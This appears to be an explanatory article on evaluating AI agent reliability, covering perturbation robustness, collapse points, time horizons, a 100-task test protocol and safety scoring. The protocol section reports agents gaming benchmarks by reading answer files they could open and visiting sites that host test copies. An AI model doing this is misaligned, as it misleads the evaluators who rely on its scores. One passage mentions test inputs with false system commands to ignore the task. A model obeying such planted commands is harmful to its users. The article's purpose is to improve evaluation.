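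Gupta measured only a small part of the surface, using 20 tasks, two runs per setting, three perturbation levels (including the original requests), and two fault levels (including no faults). Both models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original requests to 88.1% at *ε* = 0.2, averaged over two scaffolds and both fault levels. Its failures rose from 5 to 19, out of 160 runs each, and a few difficult tasks among the 20 could account for most of the increase.

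The measured surface is too coarse to show how wording and faults interact. The paper reports that agents succeeded in both of two runs 96.88% of the time without stress and 84.0% of the time with both stresses at their highest. Each point should cover 20 tasks in two scaffolds, so an exact result would be a multiple of 2.5%, which neither figure is. The paper also advises readers to expect 70% to 80% in production when a benchmark reports 90%, but its experiments ran only in simulations and can't support such a rule.

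Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, reduces each curve to a collapse point. This is the lowest severity level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own baseline:

collapse point = the smallest *k* for which acc(*L*ₖ) < 0.8 × acc(*L*₀)

A model with a baseline of 90% therefore collapses at the first level where it scores below 72%. Golsefid used the 100 GSM8K problems behind *GSM-Symbolic* and created 4,473 altered versions in seven families, each with five levels. For most families, a program sorted the versions by how many characters had changed, rather than by how strong a change the generating model was asked to make. The tests covered only single answers and did not include agents.

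Among the families that keep the original answer, the models collapsed at these levels:

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | None | None | None | None |
| Typos and other noise | None | None | None | Level 2 |
| Layout | None | None | None | None |
| Irrelevant sentences | None | None | Level 1 | None |
| Longer background | None | None | Level 3 | None |
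| Conflicting instructions | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |

The table shows weaknesses that an average would obscure. GPT-4o-mini has trouble with extra text and Phi-4-mini with typos, so a developer would test each model for different things before using it. However, the highest levels of conflicting instructions resemble deliberate attacks because they include false system commands to ignore the problem.

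Collapse points are sensitive to chance when accuracy is near the threshold. Suppose a model with a 90% baseline has a true accuracy of 76% at all five levels, so it never truly collapses. With 120 independent tests per level, about the average for the smaller families, at least one measured score would still fall below the 72% collapse threshold more than half the time. The full curve with error bars is safer to rely on, and the collapse point is best used as a quick guide to it.

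Accuracy curves that average over families can also mislead. Across all seven families, o4-mini's average accuracy drops from 98% at baseline to 65% at level 5. But the seventh family contains unanswerable questions, and its level 5 questions have an impossible premise, which o4-mini recognised less than a tenth of the time. The levels in this family are different types of question, not increasing amounts of disturbance, so the steep fall at level 5 doesn't show that the model breaks down under heavy rewording.

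### Average and worst cases

An evaluator who tests an agent on several wordings of each task can summarise the results in at least three ways. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, each with ten wordings, and the agent fails a different set of ten tasks under each wording.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Average over all tasks and wordings | 90% |
| Score in the worst single wording | 90% |
| Share of tasks solved in every wording | 0% |

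The average is the right estimate for a user whose wording resembles a random one of the ten. Wordings that are more common among real users should get more weight. The score in the worst wording matters to a developer who must choose one fixed prompt for all tasks. The share of tasks solved in every wording matters when failure in any wording is unacceptable, but it keeps falling as the evaluator adds wordings, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many were used.

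An agent's lowest score across several wordings of a test partly reflects bad luck. Suppose an agent with a true accuracy of 80% takes a 100-task test once in each of ten wordings, and the wording has no effect on its accuracy. Its lowest score will still average about 74%. An evaluator should therefore use one set of runs to identify the worst wording and a new set to measure the agent's accuracy on it. Wordings that weren't tested could still produce lower accuracy.

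### A stricter bar for success

The choice of success rate matters even when the input never changes. METR, a research organisation, tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five.

A model that can sometimes do a day's work may be dependable only on much shorter tasks. Suppose a frontier model has a 50% horizon of eight hours, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks of that length, and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The odds are 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 at the 80% horizon, so the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, or two hours. A 99% success rate means odds of 99, which would limit the model to tasks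 of about five minutes. The exact ratios depend on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

An 80% horizon is still an average over tasks of similar length. The model could behave like agent A, always solving the same four-fifths of them, or like agent B. Time horizons also don't measure whether a different wording or a renamed tool would change the result.

### A protocol for a 100-task benchmark

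Before running anything, an evaluator should check the tasks, the scoring and the scaffold. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose for all agents when they removed the faulty τ-bench tasks. They also found that GAIA's correct answers were in a folder their agents could open, and that many agents went directly to websites hosting copies of the test. An agent that looks up the answers will seem both accurate and robust.

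The following plan uses 20 runs per task. People who know the subject should check that each rewording has the same correct answer as the original. It is better to base the rewordings on real user requests than on requests a language model makes up.

| Part | Runs per task | Total runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, first batch | 5 | 500 | Baseline |
| Original wording, second batch | 5 | 500 | Rerun control |
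| Five rewordings, two runs each | 10 | 1,000 | Effect of wording |
| Total | 20 | 2,000 | |

The evaluator should mix the runs from all three parts in random order, so that a change on the provider's servers affects each part alike. The two batches of original runs give ten runs per task for estimating accuracy, pass@5 and pass^5. If scores vary between runs as much as they would on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, comparing the ten original runs with the ten reworded ones has an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about four points in average accuracy.

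Running each rewording twice makes it possible to separate wording from chance. Let *p* and *q* be an agent's chances of success on one task in two different wordings. Two runs in the same wording disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*), and two runs in different wordings disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

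(*p* − *q*)²

Suppose that, averaged over all tasks, two runs of a task disagree 12% of the time when the wording is the same and 16% when it differs. The average squared difference in the chance of success between wordings is then 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04, so a change of wording typically moves that chance by √0.04, or 20 percentage points. Gains on some tasks don't cancel losses on others in this measure, but they do in a ratio of average accuracies.

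The report should include the results for each task, because the summary figures can't show where the problems are. Here are four invented airline tasks:

| Task | Successes in 10 original runs | Successes in 2 runs of each rewording | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a booking | 10 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Dependable in these wordings |
| Issue a refund | 10 | 2, 2, 0, 2, 2 | May fail in the third rewording |
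| Add a bag | 7 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | Uncertain in any wording |
| Upgrade a seat | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Beyond the agent, or a faulty task |

The refund result needs a follow-up because it could be due to chance. Even if every wording succeeded 90% of the time, both runs would fail in about five of the 500 pairs. Ten new runs of that rewording would take little compute and would usually show whether it lowers the success rate.

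Tests of faults and missing information should be added to this plan and scored separately, because they require different behaviour from the agent. Running each task five times at each of two fault rates would add 1,000 runs. It also helps to count how many faults reached the agent, as the Princeton test illustrates.

The cost depends mostly on the length of the runs. Gupta's short simulated tasks took about 2,500 tokens each, so 2,000 runs would use about 5 million tokens. At the prices he reports, that would cost about 50 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $41 with GPT-4o. The coding runs by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged about 426,000 tokens, so 2,000 of them would use about 850 million. An evaluator who can't afford that could run the original wording five times and each rewording once, which halves the cost. This is still enough to estimate the average effect of rewording, but the evaluator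 can't tell whether a failure on a particular rewording was due to chance.

### When no person checks the output

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents should be more reliable the more autonomy they have. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time may be useful, because a programmer who reviews every suggestion can discard the bad ones. The same success rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds on its own. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a closed trial to real use, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft.

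Showing that failures are rare takes many more runs than the protocol provides. If an agent succeeds in all *n* independent runs of a task, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent completes ten runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and an agent with a 1% failure rate that handles 1,000 requests a day would make about ten mistakes a day. A company could reserve such long tests for the few actions that are hard or impossible to undo, and spread the runs over the wordings and tool conditions it expects.

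The evaluation must also record how serious the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as

safety = 1 − (share of runs that break a rule) × (average severity of those runs)

with severity between 0.25 for minor violations and 1 for the worst. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that does the worst kind of damage in 1%. The researchers therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement. For an unattended agent, the number of violations at each level of severity is more useful than their average.

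An agent could ask for human help when it is likely to fail, but only if it can recognise such cases. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agents to rate their confidence in their work from 0 to 100. On GAIA, most agents were somewhat more accurate when they were more confident. On τ-bench, setting aside the least confident results helped most agents no more than setting aside results at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A company that wants to use an agent's confidence to decide which refunds a person should review would first have to test whether that confidence predicts accuracy on its own tasks.

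Approval should also expire when the system changes. A new model version, an edited prompt or an updated tool can alter the results, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals. Comparing new and old results task by task would show if a refund that used to work now fails, even if the average score has gone up.
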